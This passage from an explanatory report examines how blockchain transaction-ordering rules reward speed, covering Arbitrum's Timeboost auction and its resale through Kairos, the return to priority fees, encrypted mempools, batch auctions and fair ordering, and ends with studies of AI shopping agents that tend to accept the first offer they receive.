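The two firms mainly used the express lane for arbitrage between Arbitrum and outside exchanges such as Binance. When the price of ETH moves on Binance, many traders see it at almost the same moment, so a 200-millisecond head start is enough to reach the outdated price on Arbitrum before anyone else. About 36% of such arbitrages that Messias and Ferreira Torres identified after the launch went through the lane. The share was 11% for atomic arbitrage, in which one transaction makes all the trades on the chain.

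A minute in the lane was too expensive for a trader who did only atomic arbitrage. Selini paid 1,009 ETH for access, but its atomic arbitrages in the lane earned about 116 ETH. It could afford this because its trades against outside exchanges earned more than 2,500 ETH.

Selling a whole minute also favoured firms with a lot of capital. One trader said on Arbitrum's governance forum that competing with Wintermute was impossible, because Wintermute could make far more trades in the same minute and so could always bid more. The trader gave up bidding. In a second-price auction, this hurts the seller even if the trader would never have won, because losing bids set the price.

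On average, the winners used the lane in only about 11% of the blocks during the minute they had won, while the 200-millisecond delay applied to everyone else for the whole minute.

### Forecasting a minute in advance

Timeboost was an ahead-of-time auction, which sells a right before anyone knows exactly what it will be worth. Just-in-time auctions, such as priority gas auctions and Ethereum's block auctions, accept bids until almost the moment of execution. Timeboost's bidding closed 15 seconds before each round to leave time to record the result on the chain, so bidders had to predict what would happen 15 to 75 seconds later.

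The usual advice in a second-price auction is to bid what the item is worth to you, which is less helpful when you don't know what it is worth. The lane's value is also similar for everyone, because whoever holds it has access to the same price gaps. Together, these conditions create a winner's curse. Suppose the lane turns out to be worth 10, and five bidders forecast 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. If each bids its forecast, the bidder who forecast 14 wins, pays the second-highest bid of 12, and loses 2.

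A careful bidder instead bids what the lane would be worth if its strongest rival had made the same forecast, because that is the case in which a small change in its bid would decide who wins. With several rivals, this bid is usually lower than the bidder's own forecast.

An auction held in advance can give the lane to the wrong trader even if everyone bids well. Suppose two traders each value an opportunity at either 0 or 10, independently and with equal chances, and find out which only at the last moment. If the auction takes place before then, both bid their expected value of 5, and the opportunity is worth 5 on average to the winner. If it takes place at the last moment, a trader who values the opportunity at 10 wins whenever there is one, so it is worth 7.5 on average to the winner.

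But the seller receives only 2.5 on average from the late auction, compared with 5 from the early one, because the second-highest bid in the late auction is 10 only if both traders value the opportunity at 10. A late auction would earn the seller more if there were more bidders or if the traders agreed on the value.

*TimeBoost* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) examined how well bidders forecast their profits in about 43,000 rounds from August 2025. It estimated the profit on each trade by assuming that the trader reversed it on Binance five seconds later. The correlation between the winning bid and the profit in that minute was only 0.32 for Wintermute and 0.26 for Selini, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. Over an hour, the correlation rose to 0.88. Bidders could recognise a busy market, but they could not reliably predict which minute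 would be valuable.

Bidders seem to have relied heavily on recent profits. Their bids had a correlation of 0.50 with profits in the previous minute, compared with 0.27 with profits in the minute being sold.

*Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues, 2026), a later study of more than 200,000 rounds, confirmed the pattern but found a weaker relationship. Its correlation for winning bids rose from about 0.20 over five minutes to 0.40 over an hour.

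Poor forecasts don't necessarily lead to low revenue, because overpayments and underpayments can cancel out. In August 2025, Wintermute and Selini paid about $579,000 for the lane. This was 27% of their estimated profits on the trades that made money, or 54% of their estimated profits when losing trades are included. Some of the apparent losses may have come from trades made for other reasons, such as reducing risk, so the true share is uncertain. Both percentages are far below the share in Capponi and Zhu's model, where the auction captures nearly all of the profits.

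### Resale through Kairos

Kairos bought control of the lane one minute at a time and resold access for individual transactions. It normally collected customers' transactions in batches of about 100 milliseconds, ordered them by how much each customer offered to pay, and sent them through the lane. It later added a faster service for arbitrage against outside exchanges, which customers paid for through an off-chain subscription. Although the lane itself was auctioned in advance, reselling access let traders buy it closer to the moment they needed it.

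Few traders used Kairos until 12 February 2026, when Wintermute and Selini began getting access through it and stopped bidding competitively for the lane themselves. The table summarises Öz and colleagues' findings from the resale study. The last column gives the median price paid as a share of the winning bid.

| Period in 2026 | Reserve price | Rounds with a bid | Won by Kairos | Price paid ÷ winning bid |
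|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 February | 0.001 ETH | 17,065 | 1.4% | 62.7% |
| 12–18 February | 0.001 ETH | 8,593 | 99.6% | 42.5% |
| 18–25 February | 0.0075 ETH | 194 | 23.7% | Too few rounds |
| 25 February–12 March | 0.001 ETH | 21,837 | 78.4% | 14.8% |

For most of its first week in charge, Kairos bid 0.004 ETH every time and usually paid little more than the reserve price. Then an unidentified bidder began offering 0.00397 ETH, just below Kairos's bid. Over about a day, this bidder won only 13 rounds but set the price in 1,238, so Kairos paid much more.

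On 18 February, Arbitrum's operators raised the reserve price to 7.5 times its previous level, and nearly everyone stopped bidding. Wintermute and Selini went back to the regular queue, where their average profit per trade was similar to what it had been the week before. The higher reserve price was a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but the firms could manage without the lane, and the operators withdrew the offer after a week.

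All three main bidders then took part in most rounds again, but the competition did not recover. Kairos typically bid 0.018 ETH, while Wintermute and Selini bid between 0.002 and 0.003 ETH. Since the second-highest bid set the price, Kairos usually paid only a small fraction of its own bid.

The fall from 62.7% to 14.8% exaggerates how much Arbitrum lost, because Kairos was also bidding far more than anyone had before. As a share of the two firms' estimated profits, auction payments fell only from 7.4% to 6.0%. As a share of their estimated profits from express-lane trades alone, payments fell from 12.5% to 6.7%. Messias and Ferreira Torres found that the average price of a round fell from between $10 and $30 to less than $6, but market prices were also moving less by then, which made the lane less valuable.

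With resale, the same two firms continued to dominate, and total profits stayed about the same. Resale could have been good for everyone if it had let more traders use the lane or assigned each opportunity to the trader who valued it most, but these results suggest it did neither. Öz and colleagues therefore consider weaker competition the best explanation. If two firms each value a minute at 0.010 ETH and bid against each other, the winner pays 0.010 ETH. If they both use a reseller that pays 0.001 ETH, the three can share the remaining 0.009 ETH.

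This resembles the bidding agreements that Landis and Schwartzbach modelled, but there is no known contract behind it. The researchers use "coordination" only to describe the pattern and do not claim that the firms made an agreement. It is also unclear who gained. Kairos paid about $151,000 for the lane between 1 February and 12 March and received only about $8,000 in visible payments, none of it from Wintermute or Selini, whose subscriptions are private.

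In *When Ahead-of-Time Allocation Fails*, Öz, Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026) blame the auction's problems more on a shortage of strong bidders than on its early timing. Selling the lane early may still have contributed by keeping out traders who only occasionally find a valuable opportunity. In a just-in-time auction, such a trader can outbid the large firms for that one opportunity, but under Timeboost it would have had to bid before the opportunity arose, and for a full minute of access.

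Timeboost thus required traders to commit money before they had the information they needed, which is part of what Kokotajlo feared. The damage was small because a bidder with a bad forecast could lose at most the price of one minute of access. Traders could also delay the decision by paying someone else to hold the lane.

Resale brought back some of the failed transactions that the lane was meant to prevent. Messias and Ferreira Torres found that 40.8% of the transactions in Kairos's rounds reverted, compared with 32.1% in Wintermute's. In one block, Kairos sent six transactions and the last four failed. All six succeeded when the researchers replayed each one alone at the start of the block. Kairos had apparently tested them separately, without checking whether one would use up another's profit. Customers paid Kairos nothing for the four failed transactions' place in the lane, so they had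 little reason to hold back transactions that might fail.

### Why Arbitrum gave up the auction

Timeboost's income grew quickly at first. It brought in $2,492 on its first day, according to Blockworks, and $2 million in total by early July 2025, according to The Block's *Arbitrum transaction ordering system Timeboost generates $2 million in fees* (2025). The money went to the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation of token holders that governs the chain.

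After the switch to Kairos, the operators tried to rescue the auction. From 27 April 2026, they recalculated the reserve price every minute in response to market conditions, according to *Announcement of Dynamic Reserve Price Change* (2026) by Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum. The resale study had tested a similar idea on past data. It found that a reserve price that rose with the recent variance of ETH's price would have collected at least 80% of the sum of the winning bids between August 2025 and January 2026. This assumes that bidders would not have changed their behaviour, which seems optimistic because they refused to pay the higher reserve in February.

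Within months, Offchain Labs proposed replacing Timeboost in *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026). It argued that bidding in advance for a minute's use of the lane required specialised software that few traders wanted to build. The lane also worked poorly for newer kinds of exchange, whose operators need to update prices on the chain cheaply and often but cannot buy every minute.

Entropy Advisors, a firm that had been analysing Timeboost with Offchain Labs, supported the change with figures of its own. Timeboost had raised about $7.46 million, but since the arrival of Kairos its income had fallen to a rate of about $2 million a year. About 87% of atomic arbitrage and 98% of liquidations bypassed the express lane. Entropy also compared how much of the revenue from atomic arbitrage each system captured:

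| Chain | System | Share captured |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | Timeboost | 1.74% |
| Base | Priority fees | 7.34% |
| Ethereum | MEV-Boost | 28.83% |

This comparison makes Timeboost look worse than it was because it leaves out arbitrage against outside exchanges, which was the lane's main use and the source of most of its value. The resale study's estimates suggest that Timeboost's share of that revenue was several times as large, even after Kairos took over. The figures support the narrower criticism that Timeboost earned very little from traders pursuing opportunities on the chain itself.

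### The return to priority fees

The DAO approved the change, and the new system went live on 23 September 2026, according to Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61* (2026). It is a priority gas auction with a fixed timetable:

1. Transactions wait in a private mempool, which only the sequencer can read.
2. Every 125 milliseconds, the sequencer ranks the waiting transactions by priority fee. If two offer the same fee, the one that arrived earlier goes first.
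3. It executes them in that order until the round ends or the block is full. Two rounds make up one block.
4. Any transactions left over move up in the ranking for the next round.

The boost in the last step keeps users who pay little or nothing extra from waiting indefinitely. After each round, the sequencer adds p/(2K) to the ranking of every waiting transaction, where p is the priority of the last transaction it accepted and K is the number of rounds in a block, currently two. Suppose p stays at 0.08 gwei. A transaction with no priority fee gains 0.02 gwei per round, so after four rounds, or half a second, it ranks level with the last transaction accepted without paying the extra 0.08 gwei. If demand keeps rising, it may wait longer.

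Although the name is the same, this auction differs considerably from the bidding wars of 2018:

| | Ethereum, 2018 | Arbitrum, since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can rivals see a bid? | Yes | No |
| When does bidding end? | Unpredictably, after about 15 seconds on average | Every 125 milliseconds |
| How do bidders respond to rivals? | By raising their bids repeatedly | By guessing what rivals will offer |
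| Does a failed transaction cost money? | Yes | Yes |
| Who receives the extra fees? | The miner | 97% to the DAO, 3% to a developers' fund |

This is the shift to sealed bids that Daian and colleagues expected on chains with predictable timing. A bot can still lose money if its transaction arrives in time but ranks too low to take the profit.

When the proposal appeared, forum users worried that it would expose them to sandwich attacks. Offchain Labs replied that such attacks would remain impossible because nobody outside the sequencer can see a transaction before its place in the order is fixed. This secrecy should stop outside bots from targeting particular pending trades, but users still have to trust whoever runs the sequencer not to exploit or leak pending transactions.

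Speed still matters. If a price changes on Binance just before a round closes, a fast trader may get a transaction into that round while a slower trader has to wait for the next. For two years, the operators may choose any number of rounds per block from one to ten, so a round can last from 25 to 250 milliseconds. Very short rounds would bring the system close to first-come, first-served ordering again.

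Shorter rounds might also reduce the DAO's income. In the model that Anchuri and colleagues built from Base's experience, revenue rises with each bidder's chance of arriving in time for the current round, as long as that chance is at least n/(n + 2) for n bidders. This threshold is one half with two bidders and about 83% with ten. Above it, shortening the rounds lowers revenue if it makes more bids arrive late. In the model, fees also fall more slowly as rounds become shorter than 200 milliseconds, because sudden price jumps create valuable opportunities however short the round is.

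As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study of Arbitrum's first ten weeks under the new rules. Base is the closest comparison, but it changed the length of an existing fee auction, whereas Arbitrum switched to a fee auction from a different system. The new auction should attract more bidders, since a trader can now bid for a single opportunity. But if Wintermute and Selini still face little competition, they may win with low fees, and the DAO could earn no more than it did from Timeboost.

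## Can hiding or batching orders remove the advantage of speed?

Hiding orders can stop bots from trading ahead of particular users, and batching can make small differences in speed almost irrelevant. Neither has removed the advantage of speed from a working blockchain, because bots still race to exploit price changes that everyone can see, and batch auctions cover only part of the trading on Ethereum. Ordering transactions by arrival rewards speed directly.

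### Commit first, reveal later

The sealed bids for bundles and for Arbitrum's express lane were secret from rival bidders, but somebody still received them in readable form. Cryptography can hide a transaction even from the party that orders it. The simplest method is commit-reveal:

1. The user writes a transaction, adds a long random number and computes a hash of the two. A hash is a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse or match to a different transaction.
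2. The user publishes the hash, and the block producer gives it a place in the order without knowing what it stands for.
3. Once the order is final, the user publishes the transaction and the random number.
4. Everyone recomputes the hash to check that it matches, and the chain executes the transaction in its reserved place.

The random number prevents a bot from identifying the trade by hashing every likely trade and looking for a match. A sandwich bot therefore learns of the trade only at step 3, when it is too late to get in front.

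The hash commits the sender to one particular transaction but doesn't force them to reveal it, so a sender who dislikes how things have turned out can stay silent. *EIP-8184* (Elowsson, Florentine and Ma, 2026) proposes a system of this type for Ethereum, called LUCID. A user buys a ticket in one block, reveals the transaction after that block is final, and has it executed at the start of the next block.

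*A Criticism of LUCID and Encryption-Scheme-Agnostic Encrypted Mempool Designs* explains how an attacker could exploit the option not to reveal a hidden transaction. Suppose a bot guesses that a user's hidden transaction is a large purchase of ETH. It places its own hidden purchase just ahead, waits for the user to reveal, and then reveals its purchase only if the guess was right. With ten hidden transactions of its own, the bot could choose among 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations to reveal after seeing what the user did.

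LUCID penalises senders who do not reveal, which makes guessing more expensive. If a correct guess is worth $40 to the bot and silence costs $10, an attack with a chance q of being right pays when

40q > 10(1 − q)

so the bot needs to be right more than 20% of the time. The user cannot easily tell how predictable their trade looks to others, and therefore how large the penalty needs to be. To make an attack expensive enough, the user may also have to offer a high fee for a place near the top of the block and briefly deposit 128 times that amount.

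Arbitrageurs could use the same option without attacking anyone. In an example from *Hybrid Encrypted Mempools*, a pool prices ETH at 4,500 USDC. A trader submits hidden trades, each ideal for a different market price, in steps of 10 from 4,400 to 4,590. Just before the deadline, the trader checks the actual price and reveals only the trades that make money. This is another form of blind probing, and the unused trades take up space that other users could have had. One benefit is that the pool's price catches up with the market sooner.

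The deadline also creates a new reason to be fast, because a trader with a quick connection can wait longer before deciding whether to reveal, just as a well-connected proposer can publish its block later. In LUCID, a committee of validators votes on which reveals arrived in time. If an attacker arranges for 45% of the committee to vote yes, 45% to vote no and the remaining 10% to vote both ways, the next block's builder gets the option to include the transaction or leave it out.

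### Splitting the decryption key

Threshold encryption takes the decision to reveal away from the sender. A group of key holders together creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a transaction, and each holder keeps a share of the matching private key. After the block producer has ordered the encrypted transactions, the holders release the information needed to decrypt them. Decryption requires a minimum number of holders, called the threshold, but any of the holders can make up that number.

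For example, suppose the threshold is two and the secret is 7, the height of the line y = 7 + 3x at x = 0. The three holders receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can work out the line and find the secret, but one holder alone learns nothing because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real schemes use much larger numbers, and the holders can decrypt messages without assembling the secret in one place.

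Users have to trust that too few holders will collude to read transactions early, and that enough will be online to decrypt them later. Raising the threshold makes collusion harder but makes failed decryption more likely. Decryption can also require many messages. *Maximal Extractable Value in Decentralized Finance* (2024) explains that in basic schemes every holder must broadcast a share for every transaction, so 100 holders and 1,000 transactions require 100,000 messages. *Reveal, Correct, Then Pay* (2026) describes newer schemes in which communication does not grow with the number of transactions. However, *A Criticism of LUCID* concludes that no available scheme yet meets all of Ethereum's needs, which include resistance to quantum computers.

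### What encryption leaves visible

An encrypted transaction can still reveal its size, its gas limit and the address that sent it. If that address usually buys the same token, a bot can reasonably guess that the hidden transaction does too. Users could send from a new address, but they would need to fund it in a way that can't be traced to them.

Bots already seem to exploit partial information of this kind. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) studied sandwich attacks on trades with some protection against frontrunning. On Ethereum, many victims had used order-flow auctions, which show searchers selected details of a private trade so that they can bid to trade immediately after it. The user receives part of the winning bid.

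One such service, MEV-Share, identifies each trade by a hash of its transaction hash. Another, MEVBlocker, publishes the transaction hashes themselves but mixes real trades with decoys. A searcher who reads both feeds can hash each MEVBlocker identifier and look for the result in MEV-Share. A match shows that the trade is real and lets the searcher combine the details from the two feeds. Of the victims that Heimbach and colleagues traced to at least one auction, 28.3% appeared in both MEV-Share and MEVBlocker. The leak could plausibly have come from this method, but the overlap does not prove that the attackers used it.

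Better secrecy would stop that, but it would also stop some useful trades. If nobody can see a large sale coming, traders have to wait until a later block to correct the price or to liquidate a loan that the sale has left with too little collateral. Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Encrypted Mempools Through the MEV Lens*, points out that current proposals therefore also suppress the auctions that return money to users. Searchers would probably respond by sending more blind attempts, as they did on rollups that had no public mempool.

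Encryption also does nothing about information from elsewhere, such as a price change on Binance, so arbitrageurs can still race to exploit it.

### Encrypted mempools in use

Shutter, a threshold-encryption system, has been running on Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain related to Ethereum. Its developer, brainbot (2026), reported in July that all seven key holders were online and six were active. Decryption required four holders, so any four could together read transactions early, and decryption would stop if four went offline. Another Shutter service required five of its 11 holders, and only six were online when 0xAlex, in *Keyper Compensation Program*, proposed paying holders to be more reliable.

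*The Road Towards a Distributed Encrypted Mempool on Ethereum* describes participation on Gnosis as "a substantial percentage of validators". The exact percentage matters because an encrypted transaction has to wait for a validator that supports Shutter. If a quarter of validators took part, the average wait would be four five-second slots, or 20 seconds. There appears to be no published estimate of how many attacks Shutter has prevented.

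Aptos, a separate blockchain, introduced optional encrypted transactions in October 2026, after a four-week code audit by zkSecurity (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Aptos activates Encrypted Mempool on mainnet* (2026), encryption doubles the minimum gas price and adds a fixed charge, and users' addresses and fees stay visible. Paying more for secrecy makes sense for a large trade, but most small traders may not bother.

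Ethereum's protocol has no encrypted mempool and is unlikely to get one soon. In December 2025, brainbot published a threshold-encryption proposal, EIP-8105. It then backed LUCID as the main feature of Hegotá, the upgrade planned after Glamsterdam (brainbot, 2026). In *H is for Hardness*, core developers opposed this, arguing that LUCID was immature and leaked metadata, and that few encrypted mempools were running at scale anywhere.

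Developers instead chose FOCIL, a system that lets committees of validators force a block to include pending transactions, as the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 9* (2026) announced in April. LUCID depends on FOCIL, so this was at least a step towards it. But neither LUCID nor EIP-8105 was among the 62 proposals for Hegotá that the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) graded in September. On 3 December, developers agreed to drop FOCIL too, to concentrate on defences against quantum computers, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026). They still had to ratify that decision the following week.

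Campaigners for encryption now want it included in the upgrade after Hegotá. Shutter and a company called Primev are working on a version that needs no change to the protocol. *Threshold Encrypted Mempools with mev-commit Preconfirmations* describes a design in which builders promise to include an encrypted transaction before they can read it, and lose a deposit if they break the promise. In July, brainbot said progress was slow because Primev was short of engineers.

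### From competing on speed to competing on price

Unlike encryption, batching addresses the race to act on public information. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim traced that race to continuous trading, in which an exchange processes orders one at a time as they arrive. Even if several firms see the same news at almost the same moment, the exchange has to process one firm's order first.

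Suppose a market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell, is offering to sell a share at 101 when news raises the share's value to 110. Rival firms rush to buy at the old price while the market maker rushes to cancel. If the market maker and four rivals are equally fast, it has only a one-in-five chance of cancelling in time. Otherwise it sells at a loss, and it has to recover such losses by charging ordinary traders a wider spread between its buying and selling prices.

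Budish and colleagues found that competition did not eliminate these prizes. They looked at two investments that track the same American stock index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of arbitrage opportunities between them fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, so firms had to be faster to win, but the typical profit per unit traded hardly changed.

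They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and executes them together at one price. In this small batch, each order is for one share:

| Buyer | Will pay up to | Seller | Will accept at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 104 | D | 98 |
| B | 102 | E | 101 |
| C | 99 | F | 103 |

At any price between 101 and 102, A and B want to buy and D and E want to sell. The exchange might choose 101.5. All four then trade at that price, regardless of the order in which they arrived, and their combined gain is 7.

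The order of arrival could matter a lot in a continuous market. If D's offer arrived first and C took it at 98, A might then buy from E at 101, leaving B with only F, whose price is too high for B. The combined gain would be only 4. A sandwich attack also fails in the batch, because an attacker who buys and sells in it pays and receives the same price, 101.5.

The market maker with the outdated offer does better too. It has until the end of the interval to cancel. If it doesn't cancel in time, several firms will bid for its share and push the price close to 110, so most of the prize goes to the market maker instead of the fastest firm. Speed still helps when news arrives right at the end of an interval, but if intervals last 100 milliseconds, a firm that is 0.1 milliseconds faster would benefit in only about one in a thousand of them.

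Base's and Arbitrum's fee auctions also collect transactions for a fixed time, but the sequencer then executes them one after another at changing prices. Bots therefore still compete to be first, and their bids go to the sequencer or the DAO. In a frequent batch auction, bots can't pay to go first, and competition improves the price the other side of the trade receives.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

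A stock exchange's usual records contain only completed trades, so they show who won a race but not whether anyone lost it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, instead used the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data covered the roughly 350 largest listed British companies over nine weeks in 2015.

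They counted a race when at least two firms acted on the same share at the same price, so close together that none could have been responding to another. At least one attempt also had to succeed and at least one had to fail.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Frequency for a FTSE 100 share | About one race a minute |
| Most common duration | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume that took place in races | About 20% |
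| Share of wins and losses by the top six firms | Over 80% |
| Average prize | About half the smallest permitted price step |
| Cost to the market as a share of all trading | About 0.5 basis points |

Each race was worth very little, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that similar races were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They also calculated that a design without these races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

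The races are well measured, since the failed messages show directly that several firms wanted the same trade. The worldwide total is less certain because it extrapolates from nine weeks of data on one exchange to very different markets. The 17% figure is a calculation of what would happen without races, as London did not try batch auctions. Exchanges may have little reason to try such auctions, because they earn money by selling fast connections and data to the firms that race.

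### CoW Protocol and its solvers

CoW Protocol has used batch auctions on Ethereum since 2021. Its users don't send trades to the chain themselves:

1. A user signs an order that states what they want to swap and the worst price they will accept.
2. The protocol collects open orders into a batch and sends it to solvers, firms that compete to find the best way to execute them.
3. Each solver proposes trades and prices. Orders for the same pair of tokens in the same direction get the same price.
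4. The protocol chooses the proposals that give users the most above their minimum prices, and the winning solvers carry them out on the chain.

If one user is selling ETH for USDC and another is buying ETH with USDC, a solver can match them directly, which the two users in Sun's example could not arrange within a single block. If no users match, the solver trades with automated market makers or from its own stock.

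The protocol pays a winning solver the amount by which its proposal improves on the best outcome available without it, up to a limit. If the winning proposal is worth 30 to users and the best one without that solver is worth 27, the solver earns 3. If it fails to deliver, it owes a penalty. The solver therefore commits to a result before it knows the exact prices in the next block, and bears the risk that they move.

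Users seem to get better prices from this kind of competition. In *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes*, Yuminaga, Chen and Sui (2025) compared solver systems, including CoW's, with ordinary trades through Uniswap. Users of the solver systems did better for some trade sizes, and the advantage was clearer for swaps between USDC and ether than for those involving PEPE, a meme coin.

Whether batching caused the improvement is less clear, because solvers also search more trading pools than a simple trade does, and some have private stocks of tokens. Bachu, Wan and Moallemi (2024), in *Quantifying Price Improvement in Order Flow Auctions*, found an average gain of 4 to 5 basis points on trades through auctions run by 1inch and Uniswap, which do not combine orders into uniform-price batches as CoW does. They attributed the gain to greater competition for large trades. The same competition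 could explain much of CoW's advantage, especially when a batch contains only one order for a pair of tokens.

Solvers still have reasons to want speed. A solver with more recent prices can make a better offer before the deadline, and one with faster software can examine more routes. Running such an operation is expensive, and *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* (Chitra, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) showed that these costs can leave a market with only a few solvers. In its model, users might be better off if entry were restricted, because too many solvers competing for the same liquidity raise one another's costs.

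A solver normally uses pools that follow Ethereum's usual rules to trade whatever it can't match within the batch, so bots can still race to exploit the price changes those trades cause. In *Arbitrageurs' Profits, LVR, and Sandwich Attacks*, Canidio and Fritsch (2023) proposed extending the batch to the pool itself. Their pool executes all of a batch's trades at the price that will hold after the batch. If arbitrageurs compete, they push that price to the market level and make nothing from the pool. This would protect liquidity providers, but it requires more than one arbitrageur in the batch.

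### Ordering by majority vote

Fair-ordering protocols prevent any single party from choosing the order of transactions. In *Order-Fairness for Byzantine Consensus*, Kelkar, Zhang, Goldfeder and Juels (2020) asked how a network could follow the order in which its computers, or nodes, received transactions, even if some nodes lied. The natural rule is that the chain should execute transaction A before transaction B if a large enough majority of nodes received A first.

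This rule can contradict itself. Suppose three users in different places each send a transaction at the same moment, and it reaches the three nodes after these delays:

| | Transaction A | Transaction B | Transaction C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Node 1** | 10 ms | 20 ms | 30 ms |
| **Node 2** | 30 ms | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| **Node 3** | 20 ms | 30 ms | 10 ms |

Nodes 1 and 3 received A before B, nodes 1 and 2 received B before C, and nodes 2 and 3 received C before A. These majorities form a cycle, so any order the chain chooses contradicts two of the three nodes on at least one pair, even though every node is honest. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

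Kelkar and colleagues therefore weakened the rule. If most nodes received A before B, the chain must execute A no later than B, and it can put all the transactions in a cycle into one batch. The protocol does not guarantee fair ordering within that batch. Vafadar and Khabbazian (2023), in *Condorcet Attack Against Fair Transaction Ordering*, showed that an attacker can exploit this by sending as few as two transactions along suitable routes to create a cycle that includes other people's transactions, even some sent at clearly different times.

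Even without cycles, the protocol orders transactions by when nodes receive them, not by when users send them. Suppose a user's trade takes 100 milliseconds to reach most nodes. A bot close to the user sees the trade after 10 milliseconds and sends its own transaction over a private network that reaches most nodes in another 50. The bot's transaction arrives after 60 milliseconds, so honest nodes correctly report that it came first.

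Something like this seems to happen on Tron, a blockchain with a public mempool where each block producer orders transactions by when it first saw them. Tron's designers claim that this prevents about 98% of frontrunning. Heimbach and colleagues found that 12 bots made about $640,000 after fees from 38,567 sandwich attacks on Tron between July 2023 and June 2026. The bots' trades were rarely right next to the victim's. Typically, 13 transactions came between the bot's first trade and the victim's, and 23 between the victim's and the bot's second. One would expect such gaps if bots race for a place in the queue instead of buying one.

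Tron does not order transactions by majority vote, so frontrunning there does not test Kelkar and colleagues' protocol. But such a vote would help mainly against a dishonest block producer, and the bots on Tron don't appear to need a dishonest producer to frontrun.

### Evidence from working chains

The best field evidence that hiding orders reduces harm is for the simplest method, sending a trade privately to someone who promises not to misuse it. Heimbach and colleagues found no sandwich attacks by persistent attackers on Arbitrum, which for most of the period studied hid transactions from outsiders and executed them largely in order of arrival. The contrast with Tron suggests that secrecy protected users more than the ordering rule did, although the two chains differ in many other ways.

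On Ethereum, specialist bots made 30,607 sandwich attacks on private transactions in three years, for about $620,000 before fees. The libmev data, by comparison, contain almost 900,000 sandwich attacks worth $66.5 million in a single year. The two counts use different methods and don't measure how many trades took each route, but the gap is so large that the methods alone probably don't explain it.

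This kind of hiding can fail badly, as it has on Solana. Solana has no public mempool, yet Heimbach and colleagues counted 28 million sandwich attacks there, with profits of about $345 million after fees. Early in the period they studied, attacks were concentrated in the blocks of certain validators, who could see trades before executing them. From 2025, trades seemed to leak more from the applications people used to make them. Threshold encryption should help against both kinds of leak if the application encrypts the trade before anyone else sees it, but nobody seems to have measured whether it reduces attacks in practice.

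Field evidence on batching shows that users of solver auctions get better prices, but it does not separate the effects of batching and competition. The claim that frequent batch auctions would end the speed race still rests on theory and on evidence from London of how much there is to gain. Majority-vote ordering has even less support, since no large public blockchain appears to have adopted it.

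## Do the lessons and the remedies carry over to AI agents?

The clearest lesson for AI agents is that a market's rules determine whether speed is an advantage. In one simulated market, shopping agents built on language models took the first offer so readily that slower sellers had almost no chance of a sale. The remedies proposed for commitment races are harder to transfer because most need a shared system that records who committed first and enforces the result. AI agents that bind themselves by changing their own code may have no such system.

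### Agents that take the first offer

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can act as agents that search, negotiate and pay on a user's behalf. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market for such agents. Each customer wanted one to three items, such as a plate of flautas, and one or two extras, such as live music. The customer's assistant agent searched for businesses and messaged them. The businesses' agents replied with order proposals, and the assistant paid for one. A purchase was worth nothing to the customer if even one item or extra was missing.

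The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, and three smaller open models. The table shows results for five of these models, taken from Microsoft's summary of the study, *Magentic Marketplace*.

| Model | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
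| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gives a 10 to 30 times advantage, which they describe as an advantage of speed over quality. The measurement doesn't fully support that description, because the ratio compares how often agents chose early and late proposals and doesn't show how much worse an early offer could be before an agent would wait for a better one. Each model may also have made only about 15 choices, since all the percentages in the table are multiples of one fifteenth.

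The preference is still striking because the strongest models showed almost no preference for the business listed first in the search results. They could apparently compare options they saw side by side, but stopped looking once an acceptable offer arrived.

How much this harms the customer depends on who answers first. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. But when Microsoft raised the limit on search results from three to 100, the total benefit to customers using Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 1,800 to 600. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses, which made the early proposals worse.

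An AI assistant that buys from whoever answers first runs a first-come, first-served market, so sellers have the same reason to pay for speed as traders on Arbitrum once had. But the assistant can fix this problem alone, by collecting offers for a minute and then comparing them. This is a small batch auction, in which a seller gains almost nothing by answering a tenth of a second sooner.

Random turns are another solution. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded employees' real belongings in a chat channel. An agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal only when it was picked at random, so being fast did not help. This works if each person has one agent. A trader who could enter 20 agents would get 20 times as many turns, much as traders on Arbitrum improved their odds by sending copies.

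### Do newer models still do it?

The models in Microsoft's test are now more than a year old, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test on newer ones. The closest evidence is about the order in which options are listed, not the order in which they arrive. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between New York hotels and showed each set of options in two orders. Five small or older models chose the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever its price or quality. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, weighed the options to some degree.

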